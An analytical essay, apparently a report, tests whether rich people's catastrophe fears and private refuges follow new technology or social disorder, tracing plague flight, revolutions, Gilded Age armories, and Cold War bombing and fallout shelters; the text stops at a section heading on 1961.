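# Wealthy people's fears of catastrophe and their relation to new technology

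## What the fear is and how a link to technology could be tested

Some very rich people privately prepare for the breakdown of society. They build underground shelters, buy farms and houses in remote places, stockpile food, fuel and weapons, or take a second citizenship so that another country will have to admit them. Preparing to live through such a breakdown without public services is called survivalism, or prepping. The stereotypical prepper is a loner in the woods, which is partly why journalists took notice when chief executives and fund managers turned out to be prepping too. The usual explanation is that technology is changing fast, some of it is dangerous, and the people closest to it worry first.

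The journalist Evan Osnos (2017) applied this explanation to history in *La survie des plus riches*, the French translation of his *New Yorker* article "Survival of the Richest". He wrote that fascination with the end has appeared in periods of political insecurity and accelerating technological change. His main example, the United States of the late nineteenth century, does not separate these two causes. Visitors to the Chicago world's fair of 1893 marvelled at electric lighting, while workers protested against low pay and bad conditions. Richard White, a historian at Stanford University, told Osnos that many utopian novels appeared in those years, each with a dystopian counterpart. White also listed what made Americans feel that everything was about to give way. His list included a political system that no longer coped, wide gaps in income, a restless working class and falling life expectancy,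 but no technology.

When rapid invention and political trouble occur together, nobody can tell which one caused the fear. Separating them requires periods of fast invention under settled politics, or of political trouble with little new technology. Osnos describes something close to the second kind. In May 1780, smoke from forest fires in Ontario suddenly darkened New England, and farmers took the darkness for the cataclysm that would announce the return of Christ. The War of Independence was in its sixth year, and no invention played a part in the scare. But this is one episode, and the frightened people were farmers. Osnos's claim is about Americans in general, and the rich may not follow the same pattern. He also chose periods when fear was high. A fair test would include calm periods too, including any in which technology advanced quickly and wealthy people built no shelters.

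### Elites, catastrophes and refuges

The sociologist Shamus Khan (2014), in *Rethinking elites*, defines elites as those with "vastly disproportionate control over, or access to, a resource" that they can convert into other resources. He separates people who possess something, as the very rich possess their bank accounts, from people who occupy a position of power, such as government officials. In this report, "elite" covers both people with great wealth and people who command large institutions. A billionaire who buys a shelter has chosen to spend his own money on it, whereas a minister has a shelter only while in office, so the minister's shelter is better evidence of state planning than of the minister's own fear. Khan also warns against treating elites as a single body, since they compete over whose resource counts for most. A finding about hedge-fund managers may not hold for heads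 of government, or even for software founders.

A catastrophe is an event that breaks down social order or kills on a very large scale. Human extinction is the extreme case. It needs its own name because a bunker is worth having only against events that somebody survives, so anyone who prepares to live through a disaster is planning for something short of extinction.

A private refuge is a bunker, remote estate, foreign home or second citizenship that someone acquires at least partly to escape a catastrophe. That motive can be hard to identify because, as LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pointed out to Osnos, the decision to buy such a place is bound up with the decision to buy a holiday home. Even the owner of a lakeside house with a generator and a well may not know whether it is a refuge or a holiday home.

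Fearing an event, thinking it likely, and paying to hedge against it are different things, though writing on this subject tends to conflate them. A nervous flyer dreads a crash he knows is very unlikely. Someone else may think a nuclear war quite likely but spend nothing on protection because he believes no shelter would save him. People buy fire insurance calmly, without expecting a fire. In an interview for Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, Osnos said the people he had met described what they were doing as hedging. Evidence seldom shows more than one of the three. Property deals show hedging, surveys mostly record judgements of likelihood or severity, and people reveal dread only in candid conversation, if at all.

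### Four rival accounts

According to the technology account, new machines cause the fear. If this is right, preparation should pick up soon after a dangerous technology appears or becomes widely known, in calm times as well as troubled ones, and probably earliest among those who understand it best. A popular version appears in BBC Science Focus' *Here are the new luxury (and very weird) doomsday bunkers*, which attributes the fear to artificial intelligence, pandemics, global warming and "a hundred other factors". With a list that long, the explanation would fit any decade. To make the technology account testable, its proponents have to name the technology, so that the account can be rejected if the dates do not fit.

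According to the disorder account, inequality, unrest and distrust of government cause the fear. If this is right, the rich should prepare more after strikes, riots, bank failures and bitter elections, even in decades without a striking invention, and less when institutions recover. They should be fairly untroubled by fast invention under a trusted government.

Another possibility, the borrowed-scenario account, is that the rich have a steady fear of losing what they have, and the newest technology only shapes which disaster they imagine. The Independent reports a similar view from the writer Douglas Rushkoff, who has grown used to billionaires convinced that a great disaster is coming. Some imagine a pandemic worse than Covid, some a nuclear war, and some an uprising against the wealthy, but they all want to escape. Rushkoff thinks they are running from the poverty they leave behind. If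 this account is right, the disaster they name should change from one generation to the next, while their level of fear and much of their preparation stay the same.

The last account is that fear among the rich may have stayed constant, while only their wealth and the number of reporters writing about their fear have grown. This wealth-and-publicity account predicts that purchases will rise as fortunes grow or refuges get cheaper, but that the proportion of people who prepare will hardly change at any given level of wealth.

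These accounts can combine, which makes some fears hard to classify. Osnos said in a radio interview that a common worry in Silicon Valley was that driverless cars and lorries would put many people out of work, and that the unemployed would turn on those responsible for the technology. Artificial intelligence sets off this fear, but the investor is afraid of a crowd. Whether a researcher counts it as a fear of technology or of disorder will therefore depend on whether they ask only what set off the fear or only what the investor expects to happen.

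It is therefore better to test each period with three separate questions: what triggered the fear, what event people feared, and what they built the refuge to withstand. The answers differ between accounts.

| Account | Trigger | Feared event | Refuge design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | A dangerous new technology appears or becomes known | The direct harm that it does | Protection against that harm, such as blast doors or air filters |
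| Disorder | Strikes, riots, financial crises, loss of trust in government | Crowds, confiscation, failure of public services | Protection against people: distance, guards, a foreign passport |
| Borrowed scenario | No consistent trigger | Whatever the newest technology suggests | Much the same in every period |
| Wealth and publicity | Larger fortunes, cheaper refuges, more press coverage | No consistent pattern | Whatever money and fashion allow |

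All of the tests have flaws. Triggers are hard to date, because a building takes years to complete and press coverage may come years after that. The feared event is hard to identify, because people name the initial event but prepare for what follows. Osnos told Fresh Air that his subjects thought less about the initial event than about the aftermath. A man who says he fears a pandemic may be stocking ammunition against looters, so a description of what he fears should include the aftermath.

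Refuge design is useful evidence of what people fear because building a refuge costs money, and people are more careful with money than with talk. Jerry Prince and Russ Alan Prince, who work in the business of advising the very rich, write in Financial Advisor that the type of bunker depends on the threat the buyer has in mind. A shelter against nuclear war has to be well away from cities and military bases and have its own water supply. Buyers worried about a pandemic add air filtration and medical supplies. Inferring fear from design can still go wrong. The best-known luxury shelter in the United States occupies a former missile silo in Kansas, which army engineers built to survive a nuclear strike. One buyer told Osnos that he feared social conflict, but he got walls fit for a nuclear war because the silo already had them.

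### Refuges as insurance

The arithmetic of risk supports the wealth-and-publicity account. Yishan Wong, an early Facebook employee who ran the discussion site Reddit from 2012 to 2014, explained the reasoning to Osnos in an email. He wrote that most people assume improbable events never happen, while technically minded people look at risk mathematically. In his view, the technology industry's preppers do not necessarily think collapse is probable. They see it as remote but very bad, and given how much money they have, spending a fraction of it on protection is logical. People in Silicon Valley call this protection "apocalypse insurance".

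Suppose that a refuge costs *c*, that a catastrophe would kill its owner without it, and that with it the owner is certain to live. Suppose too that the owner has wealth *W* and would give up a share *s* of it to survive. Survival is then worth *sW* to him. If the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, the refuge brings an expected benefit of *p* × *sW*, and buying pays when that exceeds the cost:

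*p* > *c* / (*sW*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a refuge costs $5 million and its owner would give up half of what he has to save his life, so that *s* is 0.5. For someone with $10 million, the break-even probability is 100 per cent. The refuge costs all he would pay for his life, so it is worth buying only if he is certain of disaster. The break-even probability falls to 10 per cent at $100 million, 1 per cent at $1 billion, and 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000, at $100 billion.

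Purchases of refuges can multiply while beliefs stay the same. Rearranging the same formula gives the wealth at which a person with a fixed belief starts to buy, *c* / (*sp*). Suppose every rich person in a country always puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 per cent, and only those with more than $2 billion buy. If the number of people above that line rises from ten in one decade to fifty in the next, the number of refuges also rises from ten to fifty, and a reporter who counts them will describe growing fear. A fall in price has the same effect. Half a floor in the Kansas silo was on offer at about $1.5 million, and at that price the line drops to $600 million.

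The largest fortunes have grown a great deal. By Khan's figures, the richest 0.01 per cent of Americans took more than a fifth of the value that economic growth created in the United States after 1975. This also complicates the disorder account. Widening inequality may cause resentment and so give the rich more to fear, but it also raises *W* for the people at the top and lowers the probability at which a bunker makes sense to them. Both accounts therefore predict more refuges in unequal times, so a count of refuges cannot distinguish between them, though the tests of feared event and design might.

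If a buyer reasons in Wong's way, a purchase shows only that his estimate of the risk is above his threshold. The threshold for someone with $100 billion is so low that the purchase gives almost no information about his estimate. The same purchase by someone with $20 million, whose threshold is 50 per cent, would suggest either that he is truly alarmed or that he just wanted a place in the countryside.

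Michael Cohen, in Pearls and Irritations' *Why billionaires building doomsday bunkers can’t predict the next global catastrophe*, is therefore right that such purchases do not forecast anything. He then argues that they show very privileged people miscalibrating risk by overestimating rare and dramatic threats. That does not follow, because if a refuge is insurance, as he also says, someone could buy one while putting the chance of needing it at only one in ten thousand. To show miscalibration, he would need to know what probabilities the buyers had in mind, and he gives no measurement of them.

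The formula leaves out a lot, most obviously that refuges can fail. If a refuge saves its owner only one time in ten, the threshold is ten times higher, and the billionaire's 1 per cent becomes 10 per cent. The Princes note that owners need advance warning to reach a bunker, and that few would be likely to arrive in time in a full-scale nuclear war. The formula also omits a refuge's other uses, which lower the threshold. If $4.5 million of the $5 million buys a house that the family enjoys every summer and can sell again, the insurance itself costs $500,000, and the billionaire's threshold falls to 0.1 per cent.

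The probability has to cover the years for which the refuge stays usable, so 1 per cent over twenty years means roughly 0.05 per cent in each year. Upkeep and staff add to the cost throughout. The share *s* might also be larger for the very rich than for the merely rich, because someone who gives up half of $100 billion still has $50 billion. That would lower their threshold further. On the other hand, the formula values life in a ruined world as highly as life in this one, and some people would not. It also leaves out dread and the influence of friends who have bought property in New Zealand.

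Finally, the formula treats *p* as something a person cannot change, which is true for most people. But someone who runs a large company or a government department may be able to change the odds of some catastrophes, so a sensible comparison for them includes what the same money and effort would do if spent on prevention.

### What the evidence can bear

Testing any of this requires knowing who has a refuge and why, which owners try hard to hide. Osnos came to the subject by accident, when the head of a technology company sitting next to him on a plane told him to look at survivalists in Silicon Valley and warned that he would find little about them in public. Some people he approached would speak only anonymously, and one venture capitalist refused an interview, saying that anonymity was priceless. It is hard to say whether those who did talk were more frightened than those who stayed silent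 or only less discreet.

Where evidence is lacking, reports rely on rumour. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has been building a large compound in Hawaii. According to Fortune (2024), which drew on reporting by *Wired*, crews working on separate parts of the site could not discuss them with one another, and anonymous sources speculated about a post-apocalyptic bunker or even a vast underground city. Dave Smith (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure in his secret Hawaii compound*, reported Zuckerberg's denial that the structure is a doomsday bunker. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ counters that it seems to have blast-resistant doors, an escape hatch and its own supplies of energy and food. If so, the design is some evidence against the denial. But RTÉ also presumes that Elon Musk has a bunker, while conceding that no specific details of one are available.

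Much of the remaining evidence is a handful of anecdotes. Hoffman guessed in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some form of apocalypse insurance, and immediately qualified the guess with the remark about holiday homes. IMD's *What tech’s survivalist billionaires should be doing instead* repeats the estimate, along with another line from the same *New Yorker* article, about an investor who keeps his helicopter fuelled. The estimate still comes from a single interview with Hoffman, though each repetition looks like more evidence.

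Sellers are the other main source. The developer of the Kansas silo told Osnos that he had sold every unit except his own, and Osnos attributed the claim to him when repeating it on the radio. The Princes end their article by reminding fellow advisers of the "tremendous benefits" open to professionals who can help the ultra-wealthy protect themselves. They also report the closest thing to a repeated measurement of refuge-building. About a sixth of the family-office executives surveyed in 2015 said that they had arranged or were arranging safe locations for the families they serve, compared with 64.2 per cent of a different group in 2024. The increase is large, but two readings from different samples do not establish a trend, and a rise in purchases could come from *W* as easily as from *p*.

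Longer series measure other things. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) is the twenty-first in an annual series. Its main survey used 1,302 responses from academics, officials, business leaders and others in the Forum's network, whom the Forum did not choose for their wealth. It asked them to rate 33 risks to the world and describe the outlook on a scale from calm to stormy, but not whether they feared for themselves or had refuges. The Forum also uses a companion survey that asked more than 11,000 business leaders about threats to their own countries. PwC's *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026) asked 4,454 chief executives, many of them wealthy, how exposed their companies were to financial loss in the coming year. Its chart of executives' confidence in their companies' growth goes back only to 2008, and PwC changed the answer scale in 2022.

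The oldest candidate is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to show how close it judges humanity to be to destroying civilisation. According to Osnos, the hands were at their safest setting, seventeen minutes to midnight, in 1991, and at three minutes in January 2016. The first setting came with the end of the Cold War, and for the second the *Bulletin* cited tension between Russia and NATO and a record year of warming. The Clock's movements follow politics and climate more closely than invention, and they record how a panel of eminent scientists and other experts judges the danger to everyone, not what individuals privately fear or do to prepare.

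No known survey has asked wealthy people the same question about their personal fear of catastrophe over several decades. For most periods, the record consists of what people wrote and said at the time, where they fled, and what they built.

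## Plague, revolution and industrial unrest before the 1930s

### Flight from plague

Wealthy people fled plague for centuries before anyone could blame a machine for a catastrophe. Giovanni Boccaccio's *Decameron*, finished in the early 1350s, is set during the Black Death, which reached Florence in 1348. Seven young women and three young men leave the city with their servants, stay at country houses and tell stories. Boccaccio invented the ten storytellers, but his introduction describes Florentines who abandoned their homes, property and relatives because they thought no medicine against plague was as good as flight. He did not think flight was reliable, since some who left fell ill anyway and peasants were dying in the fields outside the city.

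Day labourers could rarely leave a city during a plague, because they had no second house or money for lodgings, and no income while they were away. When plague struck London in 1665, Charles II moved his court to Salisbury and then to Oxford, and many merchants, clergymen and physicians left too. The historian Paul Slack found in *The Impact of Plague in Tudor and Stuart England* (1985) that plague deaths in London were increasingly concentrated in the poorer parishes at the edge of the city. Flight by the rich explains part of that pattern, but their sturdier houses, which had fewer rats, probably explain some of it too.

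Some people with power did not feel free to leave during a plague. In 1527 clergy in Breslau asked Martin Luther whether a Christian might flee. He replied that people could save themselves if nobody depended on them, but that preachers and magistrates had to stay. London's lord mayor stayed during the plague of 1665. Unlike a rich merchant, he had official duties in the city, so we can infer little from his staying about how frightened he was.

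The rich, then, seek refuge even when no new technology frightens them. Their flight from plague is also weak evidence for the disorder account, because they were fleeing infection, which threatened them directly.

### Revolution as a recurring fear

Landowners had feared peasant revolts since the Middle Ages. The French Revolution gave them a larger fear, that a new government might abolish their rank and take their land by law. In the summer of 1789, rumours that brigands were coming to destroy the harvest spread through the French countryside, and peasants in several regions attacked châteaux and burned the records of what they owed. The king's brother, the Count of Artois, left France within days of the fall of the Bastille, and many other nobles followed. Leaving saved their lives, but many lost their estates because the revolutionary state confiscated and sold emigrants' property. The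 owners received no compensation until 1825, when Artois was king as Charles X.

In January 1848 Alexis de Tocqueville, a landowner and member of the French parliament, told his fellow deputies that they were sleeping on a volcano. He warned that the working class had moved on from wanting a change of ministers to questioning the right to own property. The next month a revolution overthrew King Louis-Philippe, who fled to England, and in March Prince Metternich, the Austrian chancellor, fled Vienna. In 1871 a revolutionary government, the Commune, held Paris for about ten weeks. It left the Bank of France largely alone. But in its last days, as the army retook the city and killed thousands, its supporters shot the archbishop and burned the Tuileries Palace.

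France had no railways in 1789, but by 1871 it had a national rail network and the telegraph. Yet property owners still feared much the same event, in which a crowd would take the capital and somebody would then take their property. They imagined it by remembering the last revolution. This fits poorly with the borrowed-scenario account, under which they would have drawn on the newest technology.

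In Russia the fear of revolution came true. The day after the Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917, they abolished private ownership of landed estates without compensation. They nationalised the banks in December, repudiated the state's debts early in 1918 and took over large-scale industry that summer. More than a million people, most of them not rich, left the country in the following years. The Yusupovs, one of the wealthiest families in the empire, retreated to their property in Crimea, where Russian aristocrats had long spent their holidays. They were safe there for a time, but in April 1919 a British battleship evacuated them along with the tsar's mother. Felix Yusupov brought out jewels and two Rembrandts, which he later sold, but the family left behind its palaces, land and factories.

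Russian owners who had worried about confiscation therefore faced a real danger, though social resentments or guilt may also have fed their worry. Rich people elsewhere did not necessarily judge the odds well. Some in the United States had expected a revolution since the 1870s, but none came.

### The strike of 1877 and the armories

A financial panic in 1873 put large numbers of Americans out of work, and according to Jacobin's *The Counterrevolution of 1877* (2026), workers in several cities spent the following years demanding relief and public jobs. In July 1877 the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad cut wages by 10 per cent, on top of earlier cuts. The strike that followed spread as far west as Nebraska and involved 100,000 workers, according to an estimate repeated by the National Endowment for the Humanities. About 40 people died in Pittsburgh. American Heritage (2024) reports that strikers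 there burned the main station and 38 other buildings. A local newspaper said this might be the start of a civil war "between labor and capital".

A few rich men left a record of what they feared. The railway financier Jay Gould declared that the 1877 rail strike marked the start of a "great social revolution", which he expected to end in monarchy. John Hay, once Abraham Lincoln's secretary and by then married into a railway fortune, thought it had shown the country "at the mercy of the mob". American Heritage quotes both. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *1877 rail strike changed minds on labor* reports that the historian Philip Dray thinks the leaders of industry were frightened most by St Louis, where a relatively peaceful general strike closed the whole city. People there talked of an "American Commune", and 10,000 marched through the streets singing the "Marseillaise".

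Over the next decades many armories went up in American cities. An armory was the headquarters of a unit of the National Guard, as the states' volunteer militias now called themselves. Guardsmen kept their weapons there, drilled in a large hall and used the other rooms as a club. Robert Fogelson's standard history, *America's Armories* (1989), traced the buildings' castle-like design to the upper classes' fear of class warfare. Todd (1993), in *Army National Guard Armories in New York State*, drew on Fogelson's work and put the number of new armories in the Northeast and Midwest in the hundreds. New York State led, and nearly 40 of its armories from about 1880 to 1910 survive. Todd thought that another 30 or 40 might have disappeared. Rhetorikos' *Class Warfare Castles to Community Centers* cites Fogelson's figure of two dozen for New York City alone from the 1880s onwards.

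Rich New Yorkers helped pay for the Seventh Regiment Armory, the model for other armories. The regiment recruited from the city's elite, and newspapers called it the "Silk Stocking Regiment". When the city offered it a site on what is now Park Avenue but no money to build, members and wealthy citizens gave $200,000, and the regiment raised another $150,000 in bonds, according to the National Park Service's *Seventh Regiment Armory*. Yanwar's *7th Regiment Armory* lists John Jacob Astor and William H. Vanderbilt among the donors. Middle-class people also gave, as an investment in their own protection from civil strife.

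Bruner (2013), in *The Seventh Regiment Armory Commission and Design*, argues that the project was a direct response to conflict between labour and capital. The strike of 1877 cannot have started the campaign, because the regiment had wanted a new building since the years after the Civil War and began raising money in 1876, though the strike may well have encouraged donations. Earlier unrest could have prompted the project, since the city had been sending the Seventh against rioters since 1834, and Bruner's argument covers the whole of the 1870s. But the members also wanted somewhere splendid to meet, and they hired Louis Comfort Tiffany to decorate it, so it is hard to separate their fear of unrest from their desire for luxury.

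Taxpayers paid for nearly all the rest. In 1884, amid growing concern about riots, New York State set up a board to build armories in New York City with money from city bonds. Its members were the mayor, two commissioners and two National Guard officers. According to the Landmarks Preservation Commission's *First Battery Armory* (1989), the board built ten armories. The seventh, finished in 1903, cost $319,654. Patronage shaped many of the contracts, so the number of armories partly reflects how much work politicians wanted to hand out. Illinois gave no money for armories until after 1900. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Armories*, Chicago's First Regiment, whose members were wealthy, built its own castle-like armory in 1890, while the city's four other Guard organisations went on renting.

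The designs suggest that the builders expected an enemy on foot without artillery. A few men on the roof were to hold the building while the rest were out on the streets, and riflemen inside could clear the entrances for troops coming and going. Barred windows kept intruders out, doors that opened outwards were hard for a crowd to force, and the armory had its own heating, lighting and power in case of a siege. Even against such an enemy, some of the defences were for show. The Landmarks Preservation Commission found that the First Battery's slit windows were of little practical use to riflemen and that its battlements could not have stopped heavy fire. Lienhard, a historian of technology at the University of Houston, adds that an ordinary fire could have set off the contents of an old armory "like a Roman candle".

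An armory was a base from which soldiers could march out to defend other people's property. It was not a private refuge, since Astor and Vanderbilt had no plan to live in one. The armories' backers stayed and prepared to use force, which is neither exit nor voice in Albert Hirschman's terms. The states did use force, and their militias intervened in 23 labour disputes in 1892 alone, according to a count by the historian David Montgomery in The New York Review of Books.

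### Giving money away

Andrew Carnegie, the steel manufacturer, proposed philanthropy as another response. In the 1889 essay now known as "The Gospel of Wealth", he warned that "rigid castes" were forming and that their ignorance of each other bred distrust. He blamed the scale of modern production. Masters had worked beside their apprentices in the old workshops, he wrote, but the owner of a mine or factory with thousands of workers knew almost none of them, and to them he was "little better than a myth". Carnegie thought cheap goods justified this change and did not want to reverse it. He wanted rich men to give their fortunes away for public purposes while they were alive, and he went on to pay for nearly three thousand public libraries.

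John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, paid for the University of Chicago. Osnos reports that he gave out of a sense of Christian duty, and quotes Joel Fleishman, who has written a study of American foundations, as saying that Rockefeller and Carnegie both wanted to change the systems that produced social ills. This view is generous. Carnegie's libraries did nothing for steelworkers' wages, and in 1892 his company broke the union at its works in Homestead, Pennsylvania. His manager, Henry Clay Frick, fenced the plant and sent for armed guards. At least ten people died in the fighting, and the state militia moved in. Carnegie's fortune paid for both the libraries and the guards, so philanthropy and force did not come from different kinds of rich people.

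It is also unclear how much of the giving came from fear. The economist Paul Krugman regards it as largely public relations, but adds that the robber barons must have believed they needed it. If so, libraries were partly a way to ease resentment. But Rockefeller spoke of duty, and Carnegie may simply have enjoyed being thanked. Gilded Age donors' gifts to a regiment with a long record of action against rioters are much better evidence of fear than their gifts to libraries.

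### Utopias, dystopias and Richard White's reading

Novelists of the period imagined both outcomes. In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a man falls asleep in Boston and wakes in the year 2000 to find that a peaceful socialist order has replaced private capital. The book was so popular that admirers founded Bellamy clubs across the country. Ignatius Donnelly, a former congressman from Minnesota, answered with *Caesar's Column* (1890), set in New York in 1988. An oligarchy rules a brutalised working class, and a secret brotherhood rises against the oligarchs. Airships drop poison bombs on the oligarchy's troops, and the rebels stack the dead into a monument and seal it with cement. The hero escapes by airship to a colony in the mountains of Africa, and the colonists wall it off from the rest of the world. In Jack London's *The Iron Heel* (1908), 0.9 per cent of Americans own 70 per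 cent of the wealth, and their private armies destroy an uprising called the Chicago Commune.

The war in Donnelly's book, like the one in London's, comes from the gap between rich and poor. Donnelly's airships may suggest a fear of technology, but they only make the killing faster. Donnelly was a populist and London a socialist, and both were warning readers about the oligarchs rather than speaking for the rich. Their sales show what gripped the public, which may not be what Jay Gould feared.

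Discussing novels like these with Osnos, Richard White interpreted the period in terms of inequality, unrest and political failure. Nothing in his account suggests that the electric lights of the Chicago fair frightened anyone. He also said people felt American progress had stopped. If he is right, the dread accompanied a sense that the country was stalling, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress was moving too fast.

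### Railways, dynamite and electricity

Railways were the most important technology in this unrest, though the rich hardly feared the railways themselves. Railway companies' wage cuts began the strike, and their tracks ran through the middle of cities. Stowell (1999), in *Streets, Railroads, and the Great Strike of 1877*, argues that the strike was in large part an uprising by urban communities that had put up with terrible accidents and constant disruption to trade and ordinary movement. Railways also spread the revolt. The historian Paul Gilje, quoted in Jacobin's *Class War Is an American Tradition* (2023), observed that most violent strikes before 1865 were local and that rioting afterwards became "national in scope". A rich man in New York had more reason to worry about a strike in West Virginia once trains connected the two. However, Gould and Hay said they feared revolution and the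 mob, and Gould, who owned railways, worried about the people who worked on them.

Dynamite comes closest to a technology that the rich feared for its own sake. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and it gave one person the power to kill many at once. In May 1886 somebody threw a dynamite bomb at police during a labour rally in Chicago's Haymarket Square, and seven policemen died. Three years later the architect John Root drew his first design for the First Regiment's castle. The Architecture Professor's *The Art of the Wall* (2021) connects the drawing with fear of more labour violence after a letter from the union leader Samuel Gompers, a fear the bombing had clearly made worse. But the armories of the period were designed to withstand crowds, and their street-facing windows were a poor defence against explosives.

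Electricity hardly figured in wealthy people's fears. Militiamen from the First Battery helped to put down a strike by Brooklyn's streetcar drivers in 1895, when the city's electric cars were only a few years old. The drivers were striking over pay and hours, which drivers of horse-drawn cars could also have done.

### The three tests applied

| Case | Trigger | Feared event | What the refuge or defence could withstand |
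|---|---|---|---|
| Plague, 1348 to 1665 | Disease arrives | Infection | Contact with the sick, if the owner left early |
| France, 1789 to 1871 | Hunger, political crisis, a lost war | Crowds, then loss of property | Danger to the person, while land stayed exposed |
| Russia, 1917 | War and the collapse of the monarchy | Confiscation | Very little, beyond what owners could carry abroad |
| United States, 1877 to about 1910 | Depression, wage cuts, strikes | Class war | A crowd without heavy weapons |

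On all three tests, the American case looks like a fear of disorder. Technology may still have been an indirect cause of that fear. Carnegie argued that machines made production so large that owners and workers became strangers. The evidence cannot confirm or rule out this weaker claim, because the railways and steel mills that transformed American technology after the Civil War also created the fortunes and the grievances.

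Todd dates the decline of the fear of class warfare to about 1910, when architects in New York began to treat towers and battlements as decoration. Cars, aeroplanes and electric power were still spreading then, and wealth had not become more equal. Fortune (2026) reports that in Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman's reconstruction of American wealth shares back to 1913, the share of the richest 0.1 per cent peaked in 1916 and again in 1929. This is partial evidence that neither fast invention nor inequality was enough to keep the fear going. Open unrest, and doubt about whether the authorities could contain it, fits the timing better.

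Armories are an imperfect gauge of that fear, though. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia, a federal law of 1903 turned the state militias from industrial police into reserves for the regular army, so architects had reason to drop the loopholes regardless of how factory owners felt. The fear also returned in 1919 with the first Red Scare, which followed the Bolshevik revolution and a wave of strikes and mail bombs. The period offers no evidence of how the rich behave when a machine threatens them directly, because no invention of these years could destroy a city in a single attack.

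## Bombers, nuclear weapons and shelters, 1930s to 1960s

### The fear of bombing

Aircraft let governments attack an inland city without first defeating the army that defended it. German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War, far fewer than died at the front. But bombers became faster and carried more after the war. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and a senior member of the government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He thought fighters would never stop enough of the attackers, so a country could defend itself only by killing the enemy's civilians faster than the enemy killed its own.

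British government planners estimated casualties from bombing by taking the number per ton of bombs in a few raids of 1917 and 1918 and multiplying it by the tonnage they expected Germany to drop. According to Richard Titmuss's official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), planners in 1937 expected a sixty-day attack to kill 600,000 people. Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole Second World War. The planners had overestimated both the tonnage and the deaths per ton, and by 1940 radar was helping fighters to find bombers in daylight.

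The technology account fits this fear well, because the bomber, a new machine, threatened direct harm, and officials with access to secret estimates were among the most alarmed. But these officials also feared crowds, and discussed using police and troops to control people fleeing London. A group of psychiatrists warned that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Neither the mass panic nor the wave of breakdowns happened.

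In September 1939 the British government moved about 1.5 million people out of the cities, mostly schoolchildren and mothers with small children. Titmuss estimated that another two million people in England and Wales had moved privately that summer, to relatives' homes, rented cottages, second homes and country hotels, which critics called "funk holes". Many of them were not rich, but few families could afford months in a hotel. In 1940, when invasion seemed close, thousands of parents paid to send their children to North America. Duff Cooper, the minister of information, sent his son and was criticised for it because his job was to keep up morale.

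Other wealthy people stayed in London and paid for better protection. Some moved into the Dorchester, a hotel with a reinforced concrete frame and a reputation for safety. During an air raid in September 1940, Phil Piratin, a Communist councillor from the East End, led several dozen people into the Savoy Hotel's comfortable basement shelter to demand decent shelters for the poor.

Many Londoners left the city during the Munich crisis of September 1938 and went home when it passed. Bombers had existed for more than twenty years by then, and people's departures had not followed the yearly improvements in the aircraft. People feared bombing, but when they left depended on the prospect of war.

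### Blast, fire and fallout

After 1945 one aircraft carrying an atomic bomb could do as much damage as a fleet of earlier bombers. American civil defence officials at first hoped to protect people in cities, as the British and Germans had done. According to *Fallout Shelters*, a set of lecture notes on Kenneth Rose's history *One Nation Underground* (2001), the federal agency in charge wanted bomb shelters in the early 1950s, but Congress refused to pay for them. By then the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb, and Design Observer traces the family fallout shelter to that weapon. In March 1954 the American Bravo test released energy equal to 15 million tons of TNT, three times what its designers expected, compared with about 16,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb.

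The distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its energy. Bravo was about 940 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so a house that would collapse a mile from the Hiroshima explosion would collapse nearly ten miles from Bravo, and the area exposed to the same pressure was almost a hundred times as large. Engineers could build shelters to survive much higher pressures, but protecting whole cities with them would have been very expensive, and the Soviet Union could respond with more or bigger bombs.

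Fire was another problem for shelters. In July 1943 British incendiary raids on Hamburg had started a firestorm, in which many small fires merge into one that draws in the surrounding air. People in basements died of heat and carbon monoxide. Physicists disagreed about whether nuclear weapons would reliably start firestorms, but if they did, people in ordinary city shelters would probably die the same way.

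Outside the area of blast and fire, the main danger was fallout. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil, which mixes with radioactive material from the bomb and drifts downwind as dust. Bravo spread contaminated coral over thousands of square miles. This is a slower threat than blast, and one that a household can do something about, because most of the radioactivity decays within weeks. If *R*₁ is the radiation rate one hour after the explosion, the rate after *t* hours is roughly:

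*R*(*t*) = *R*₁ × *t*^(−1.2)

The radiation dose rate from fallout drops about tenfold with each sevenfold increase in time after the explosion. Compared with its level at one hour, it is about a tenth after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks.

Civil defence officials measured radiation exposure in roentgens. If the rate one hour after a nuclear explosion were 1,000 roentgens an hour, someone who stayed outdoors from then on would receive about 3,400 roentgens in two weeks. Roughly 450 would be enough to kill half the people exposed. A shelter that reduced the radiation forty-fold would cut the two-week total to about 86, which most people would survive. After two weeks the rate outside would still be almost one roentgen an hour, or 22 a day, so people in the shelter could at first make only short trips outside.

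Packed earth made cheap shielding. About 9 centimetres of it halves gamma radiation, so ten such layers, or 90 centimetres, reduce it to about a thousandth. Officials also made shelters easier to build by lowering the standard. In 1955 they wanted shelters to cut radiation 5,000-fold, which took concrete walls 26 inches thick. They lowered the requirement to 1,000-fold in 1958, 100-fold in 1960 and 40-fold in 1962. Rose thought that the public went on picturing thick, costly walls long after officials had stopped requiring them.

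Fallout shelters favoured people who lived away from likely targets and had a basement or garden. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith told President Kennedy that the programme was "a design for saving Republicans and sacrificing Democrats", since the suburbs voted Republican and the cities Democratic. Even suburban families would have to leave their shelters eventually. The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Fallout Shelters Never Caught On* quotes an objection from March 1962 that survivors would need to know where to find uncontaminated ground, and might receive a lethal dose of radiation on the walk there.

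### The boom of 1961

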